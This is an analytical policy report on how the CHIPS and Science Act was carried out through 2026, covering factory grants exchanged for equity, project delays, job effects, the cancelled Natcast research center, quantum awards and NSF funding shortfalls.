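Companies that receive awards for materials now more often give the department shares in return. USA Rare Earth, which is developing a mine in Texas and magnet plants elsewhere, received a $277 million grant and gave the department shares of the same value. It also gave warrants valued at about $302 million in return for a $1.3 billion loan. Vulcan Elements gave shares in return for a $50 million grant toward a magnet factory in North Carolina, and affiliates of Crucible Metals gave shares in return for $210 million toward a refinery in Tennessee.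 The department has also taken shares in return for research awards.

A grant that buys shares of equal value is closer to an investment than a subsidy, and it helps most when private investors won't put up the money. Metals and magnets account for about 70 percent of the $765 million in factory grants that the department awarded between August 2025 and mid-July 2026. These awards stretch the purpose of the chip fund. Chipmaking equipment needs rare-earth magnets, but so do cars and missiles, and the bigger worry is that China dominates the supply.

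### What the government has paid for

By July 15, 2026, the department had made awards to 24 companies for 49 projects. By April, the latest month for which GAO gives payment figures, it had paid out $13.1 billion, or 42 percent, of the $31.2 billion in grants it had awarded. Intel had received $7.9 billion of the money paid out. The other companies had received about $5.2 billion, or 22 percent of their combined grants.

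Much of the gap is by design, since companies receive the money only after reaching milestones. Another 125 milestones were still in progress. Nine were past their anticipated completion dates, but none was past its due date.

The schedules of some of the best-known projects have shifted by years. The dates in this table are for the start of production or the plant's opening, as companies or the press had reported them by July 2026.

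| Project | Earlier date | Later date | Reported reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, second Arizona fab | 2028 | 2027 | Demand for AI chips |
| Intel, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Intel's business needs and market demand |
| Micron, first New York fab | 2028 | Third quarter of 2030 | Shortages of labor and supplies; environmental planning |
| Amkor, Arizona packaging plant | 2027 | 2028 | Move to a new site, larger project |

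TSMC's improvement partly reverses an earlier delay. The company first planned to open its second fab in 2026, and it blamed the delay partly on uncertainty about its grant. Samsung was also waiting for a grant when it postponed production in Texas in 2023.

Comparing TSMC and Intel suggests that customers matter more than grants once construction has begun. TSMC sped up because its customers wanted more AI chips. Intel has received its entire grant, yet in July 2025 it still said it might cancel the Ohio project if it could not find more customers. Demand has since recovered. Moadel reports that Intel now expects its stock of server chips to be nearly gone by early 2027 and new capacity to arrive only late that year, so an Ohio fab that opened in 2026 might have been useful.

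Micron said it revised its New York schedule after seeing how long other American fabs took, while county officials blamed shortages of labor and supplies. GAO also describes a company, probably Micron, that pushed back two projects by two years to add one elsewhere that would open sooner. If that company is Micron, the New York delay is partly a change in the order of construction, and the country may get some of the memory chips earlier.

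In October 2024, Congress passed the Building Chips in America Act, which created an exemption from environmental review. Micron still needed a review because it planned to fill more than 200 acres of wetlands. It started work in January 2026 and then faced lawsuits and local demands for binding limits on the environmental damage. The exemption came too late to matter much for TSMC in Arizona and Intel in Ohio, which had both been building for at least two years, but it could help later projects more.

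### How many jobs the law created

The most careful estimate of the law's effect on jobs comes from Erten and colleagues, who studied counties that already had chip factories. To separate the law's effect from other job growth, they compared these counties with others that had high-tech employers but no chipmakers, using quarterly data through the end of 2024. If employment rose by 300 jobs in a typical chip county and by 190 in a comparison county, the method would attribute the extra 110 jobs to the law.

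One of their estimates is about 110 extra jobs in each of 149 counties, or roughly 16,400 in total, and another is about 180 in each of 83 counties, or roughly 14,900. The similar totals are reassuring. Including another 15,000 to 30,000 jobs at suppliers and in construction, the overall gain is between 30,000 and 45,000 jobs, and wages also rose.

Hiring began to pick up in June 2021, when the Senate passed its chip funding bill, more than a year before Biden signed the final law. Erten and colleagues think the Senate vote led chip executives to expect subsidies. That is plausible, but the global chip shortage was at its height in 2021 and gave chipmakers another reason to hire. The shortage would not have had the same effect on hiring in counties without chipmakers, so comparing the two groups of counties may attribute to the law some jobs that the shortage created.

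The study could also undercount jobs, because it leaves out new fabs in counties that had no chip industry and its data end before the government had paid most of the grants. The researchers call the gains modest for the money involved, though larger than many people expected.

### AI chips from Arizona

The United States again makes leading-edge logic chips, the clearest physical change since 2022. TSMC's first Arizona fab is in production, and Intel makes chips in the state with its newest process. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Arizona-made wafer for Blackwell, a family of Nvidia AI processors.

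Nvidia's chips, however, also need advanced packaging with stacks of fast memory before they are finished processors, and TSMC was still doing this work in Taiwan when the first Blackwell wafers came out of Arizona. Amkor's Arizona plant is supposed to provide an American alternative, but not until 2028. Until the United States has enough packaging capacity, a war over Taiwan could stop the supply of AI processors whose silicon comes from Phoenix.

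Most leading-edge production also remains in Asia. In 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association forecast that the United States would have 28 percent of the world's capacity for advanced logic chips by 2032, up from nothing in 2022. TSMC expects to have about 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometer and newer chips in Arizona once it completes the whole complex. Both forecasts depend on unfinished fabs.

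It is unclear how much of this would have happened without the subsidies. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, before Congress had passed any chip subsidy, although it was already counting on government support. The extra $100 billion it promised in March 2025 came with no new grant. AI demand is probably the main reason for the size of that promise, and it is the reason TSMC gives for speeding up its second fab.

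Tariffs probably helped too, since TSMC made the promise while Trump was threatening to tax imported chips. The Supreme Court rejected his emergency tariffs in February 2026, but tariffs on chips fall under a separate national security law. Under a trade deal from January 2026, Taiwanese companies that build fabs in the United States can import a quota of chips without paying those tariffs. The effects of this pressure and of demand are hard to separate because both grew at the same time.

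TSMC's expansion was subsidized. If half of the extra $100 billion qualified for the 35 percent Section 48D credit, TSMC would receive $17.5 billion, more than twice its original grant.

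## Chip research, science programs and AI provisions

GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had spent $506.8 million, about 5 percent, of its $11 billion for chip research, based on figures from between December 2025 and July 2026. More than two-thirds of that spending went to projects in NIST's own laboratories.

### What the research money was for

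The largest program was the National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC), which would offer shared facilities where companies and universities could build prototypes. A startup with a new kind of transistor needs working samples to attract investors, but a commercial fab has little reason to interrupt production for an experiment. The law also requires the NSTC to help train workers and set up an investment fund for startups.

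The Biden administration chose a new nonprofit, Natcast, to run the center. It gave Natcast $7.4 billion through agreements signed between November 2023 and January 2025. NIST's *Department of Commerce Finalizes Long-Term Partnership with Natcast* describes one of these agreements, worth up to $6.3 billion. Natcast signed up 200 companies and universities as members. It promised $825 million to NY Creates, an Albany nonprofit, for a center for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns on leading-edge chips. It also planned a prototyping plant in Arizona and a separate design center.

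The NSTC also had critics outside the administration. *Reforming the National Semiconductor Technology Center*, from rebuilding.tech, described the center's approach as cautious and consensus-driven, and recommended riskier research and a bigger role for the investment fund. But it also warned that cutting chip research would hurt American competitiveness, and called for the government to support the center beyond its first five years.

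The other three programs were smaller:

- **Advanced packaging.** In January 2025 the department awarded $100 million each to Absolics, Applied Materials and Arizona State University. Absolics and Applied Materials were developing better substrates, the base layers that connect chips within a package.
- **Measurement.** NIST started 65 projects in its own laboratories. One is developing reference samples of very pure materials, and another is working on 3D images of features beneath a chip's surface.
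- **Digital twins.** The Semiconductor Research Corporation, a nonprofit, received $285 million for an institute devoted to computer models of production lines. Engineers can try out a change on such a model before they risk it in a real fab.

### How the department canceled most of it

On August 25, 2025, Lutnick told Natcast in a letter that its agreement was void. Lutnick (2025) wrote that the Biden administration had established Natcast in violation of federal law. The Government Corporation Control Act bars an agency from creating a corporation to act on its behalf unless Congress specifically allows it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that Congress had authorized a research center but not a private corporation to oversee it. The office had previously advised that Natcast was legal but reversed itself after finding what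 it considered errors in its earlier reasoning.

The department probably had reasons beyond the legal problem. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that Lutnick also called Natcast a "slush fund". Officials told GAO that they changed the center to match the administration's priorities, and they gave the same explanation for ending the digital-twin institute in December 2025. The department ended that award under a contract clause allowing termination for convenience, without claiming that anyone had broken the law. If legality had been the only concern with Natcast, the department could have looked for another operator and kept the planned facilities.

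Natcast laid off all its employees and closed in September 2025. The department recovered most of the money it had paid, but $64.1 million had already gone to third parties for costs such as leases. GAO estimates that the change also wasted at least two years of planning. The digital-twin institute, which had more than 100 members, shut down in February 2026.

The outcome of the three packaging awards is less clear. One recipient received about $11.3 million for milestones it completed through April 2025. It kept completing milestones for another ten months without being paid, then stopped work in February 2026. The department terminated a second award in April. The third recipient had received nothing, and in July officials were still deciding what to do with the two remaining awards. The delay affects one of the country's clearest weaknesses, its shortage of packaging capacity for AI processors.

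Natcast, the institute and the terminated packaging award together account for about $7.8 billion in canceled awards. The measurement program is the only one of the four programs still running much as first planned. NIST has finished one of the program's 65 projects and plans to continue the other 64. By May 2026 the projects had produced or were preparing 91 publications and 25 technical standards.

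In April 2026 the department published a new charter for the NSTC, under which it will run the center itself. The charter repeats the law's main requirements, but GAO found too little detail on how the department would meet them. The law calls for the Defense Department to help establish the center as a consortium that includes the Energy Department and NSF. A month after the charter was published, officials had not yet contacted any of these three agencies. The department had also let the research program's industry advisory committee lapse in November 2025. GAO recommended plans and timelines for the center and the committee, and either a prompt decision on the packaging awards or a new plan for that program. The department agreed to the recommendations, and GAO gave it until August 2027 to carry them out.

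### Research money in return for shares

The department now awards its research money through an open call for proposals, which it published in September 2025 and amended in April 2026. Applicants start with a short white paper. If the research office is interested, it chooses whether to fund a particular research project or invest in the company without tying the money to a project, according to *CHIPS Act Funding Opportunities* (2026), a guide by the law firm Mayer Brown. The choice depends partly on which option is more likely to earn the government a profit. Either way, the company may have to provide shares, warrants, royalties or technology licenses. Applications are open until September 30, 2029, unless the department closes the call earlier.

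By late November 2026 the office had announced final awards of up to $2.8 billion and letters of intent for about $1.4 billion more. The amounts in the letters are planned, and the department must still complete its checks and approve each award.

| Recipient | Up to | Purpose | Latest announced status |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLight | $150 million | New light source for EUV lithography | Final |
| SandboxAQ | $500 million | AI to find new chipmaking materials | Final |
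| I-Pulse | $250 million | Silicon-carbide chips for harsh conditions | Final |
| Anderon (IBM) | $1 billion | Foundry for quantum chips | Final |
| GlobalFoundries | $375 million | Foundry for quantum chips | Final |
| Six quantum computing companies | $538 million | Quantum computer components | Final |
| Infleqtion | $100 million | Quantum computer components | Letter, May 2026 |
| Seven companies | $874 million | Memory, packaging, optical links and other computing technology | Letters, July 2026 |
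| Four companies | $389 million | Power chips, fusion electronics and materials | Letters, October 2026 |

GAO traces the first three awards and all the quantum money to the $11 billion research fund. The same research office issued the July and October letters. None of this reduces the separate fund for factories.

xLight wants to replace the light source in EUV machines with a laser powered by a particle accelerator. Converge Digest's *xLight Lands Federal Backing for 10× EUV Laser* reports that it plans to build the first one at the Albany NanoTech Complex. Natcast had chosen NY Creates, which runs that complex, for its own EUV center.

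Quantum computing accounts for nearly half the total. Quantum computers exploit the behavior of matter at very small scales and could eventually solve some problems that would take ordinary computers too long. In May 2026, NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 9 Companies* set out $2.013 billion in planned awards. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached* that the awards to GlobalFoundries, Rigetti, D-Wave, PsiQuantum and Quantinuum became final on September 8. IBM (2026) announced Anderon's award eight days later. NIST added Atom Computing in November and then published a notice on Diraq on November 24.

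The department requires a minority stake in each quantum company. Ivezic found in *CHIPS Act Quantum Equity* (2026) that D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantinuum each handed over shares worth the full $100 million when they signed, although about half the cash depends on later milestones. These terms protect taxpayers better than the Intel deal, which removed the milestones from Intel's factory grant. But they are harder on the companies, because one that misses its milestones will have given up $100 million of stock for perhaps half that much cash, unless its contract provides for returning some of the shares.

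Under the July letters of intent, GlobalFoundries would receive up to $300 million to put optical connections beside AI processors, Kepler up to $245 million for a new type of AI memory, and Multibeam up to $140 million for advanced packaging, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*. The largest award planned in October was $175 million for Helion, a fusion energy company that needs high-voltage power chips, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026). Commonwealth Fusion Systems, also a fusion company, would receive up to $85 million.

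The July awards have a good defense. Cytera (2026), in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, argues that the United States can't make everything itself and should pay for bottlenecks such as packaging, memory and the movement of data between chips. He adds that this approach avoids permanent state ownership, but that claim is harder to accept when the department requires a stake in every company. His argument fits the July group much better than it fits quantum computers or fusion electronics. GAO found that the department's public information on the first three final awards and the quantum letters did not explain whether or how they fit the law's four research programs.

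The new awards also serve a different purpose from the old NSTC. When the department consulted the industry in 2022, respondents asked for more shared research space and said startups struggled to raise money. Buying shares in startups helps with funding but does little for a university team or small company that needs a few days on equipment it cannot afford to buy.

### Defense and wireless programs

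The Defense Department's Microelectronics Commons has kept more of its original design. It began in 2023 with eight regional hubs that help universities and companies turn laboratory work into prototypes, and in 2024 the department announced $269 million for 33 projects. Congress provided the last $400 million for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, so the hubs will need other funding after that. A different Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, runs the $1.5 billion wireless fund. Its first round of grants, completed in early 2024, provided about $140 million, largely for testing open network equipment. A second round offered up to $420 million for radio equipment that works with other manufacturers' systems.

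### The gap in science funding

Unlike the chip programs, the science agencies had only an authorization, and NSF has fallen further behind its targets every year.

| Fiscal year | Authorized for NSF | Appropriated | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $11.9 billion | $9.9 billion | 83% |
| 2024 | $15.6 billion | $9.1 billion | 58% |
| 2025 | $16.7 billion | $9.1 billion | 54% |
| 2026 | $17.8 billion | $8.75 billion | 49% |

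Over the four years, Congress gave NSF about $25 billion less than it had authorized. NSF's 2026 budget was slightly below the $8.8 billion it received in fiscal 2022, before the law passed, and the decline is larger after inflation. A 2023 deal to raise the federal debt limit held down spending in 2024 and 2025. For 2026, Trump requested only $3.9 billion, but Congress refused to cut that deeply.

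The shortfall matters most for NSF's technology directorate, TIP, because it was supposed to grow fastest. NSF created TIP in March 2022, and the law made it permanent a few months later. TIP helps turn research into products and companies, while most of NSF funds basic research. In January 2024, NSF chose ten groups of universities, businesses and local governments for TIP's best-known program, the Regional Innovation Engines. Each group could receive up to $160 million over ten years, starting with $15 million over the first two years.

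The law authorized $3.35 billion for TIP in fiscal 2024, but NSF spent only about $620 million on it. Congress usually funds NSF's research directorates through one account and lets the agency decide much of how to divide the money, so TIP has to compete with physics, biology and other fields for a shrinking total. TIP was still starting programs in December 2025, when it announced Tech Labs, which would support independent research teams outside the usual university grant system.

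The Commerce Department's regional technology hubs program was also short of money. Congress authorized $10 billion over five years for groups of companies, universities and local governments that want to build up an industry in their region. The department named 31 hubs in October 2023, but in July 2024 it had only enough money to give 12 of them a total of $504 million. The other 19 received a federal designation and some help with planning.

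In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the department chose six more hubs for about $210 million. Lutnick canceled those awards in May, calling the selection rushed and opaque, and announced a new competition with awards planned for early 2026. His complaint about timing had some merit, but regions that had already prepared two rounds of applications had to compete again for a program with a small fraction of its authorized budget.

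### What the law requires on AI

The law treats AI mainly as a subject for research and sets no rules for AI companies. AI and machine learning come first on its list of ten key technology areas for TIP. The list also includes advanced computing and semiconductors, quantum technology, robotics, biotechnology, cybersecurity, communications, advanced energy, new materials and disaster prevention. NSF must review the list every year and use it to guide TIP's spending.

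NIST received the most specific instructions. Congress directed it to develop a framework for managing the risks of AI systems, support standards for safe and trustworthy AI, and study how to measure the performance of AI chips. The act also allows NIST to set up testbeds where researchers can look for weaknesses in AI systems. In January 2023 NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework, which companies can use voluntarily to identify and reduce the risks of their systems. Congress had already called for such a framework in an earlier law, so the 2022 act was only partly responsible for it. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

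The law supports Energy Department research on more efficient computers for AI and scientific work, and it extends the department's research to the key technology areas. The department has since become much more active in AI, but its main AI effort, the Genesis Mission, comes from a November 2025 executive order. NSF has also kept expanding the network of AI research institutes it began in 2020. At both agencies, the law supported work that probably would have gone ahead anyway, and Congress never provided the money to expand it as planned.

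### Workers and research security

The law set ambitious goals for technical education and required NSF to send a growing share of its funding to states that have historically received little. The chip training effort lost one of its main organizers when Natcast closed. Natcast's workforce center had announced $11.5 million for seven training organizations, and the department canceled those awards along with the rest.

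The research security rules cost little and have fared better. They bar researchers with federal grants from "malign foreign talent recruitment programs", through which China and other countries of concern pay scientists to transfer research or take undisclosed posts. Universities that receive NSF money must report gifts and contracts of $50,000 or more from those countries. The law also requires researchers who apply for federal grants to complete security training, and NSF began enforcing this in October 2025.
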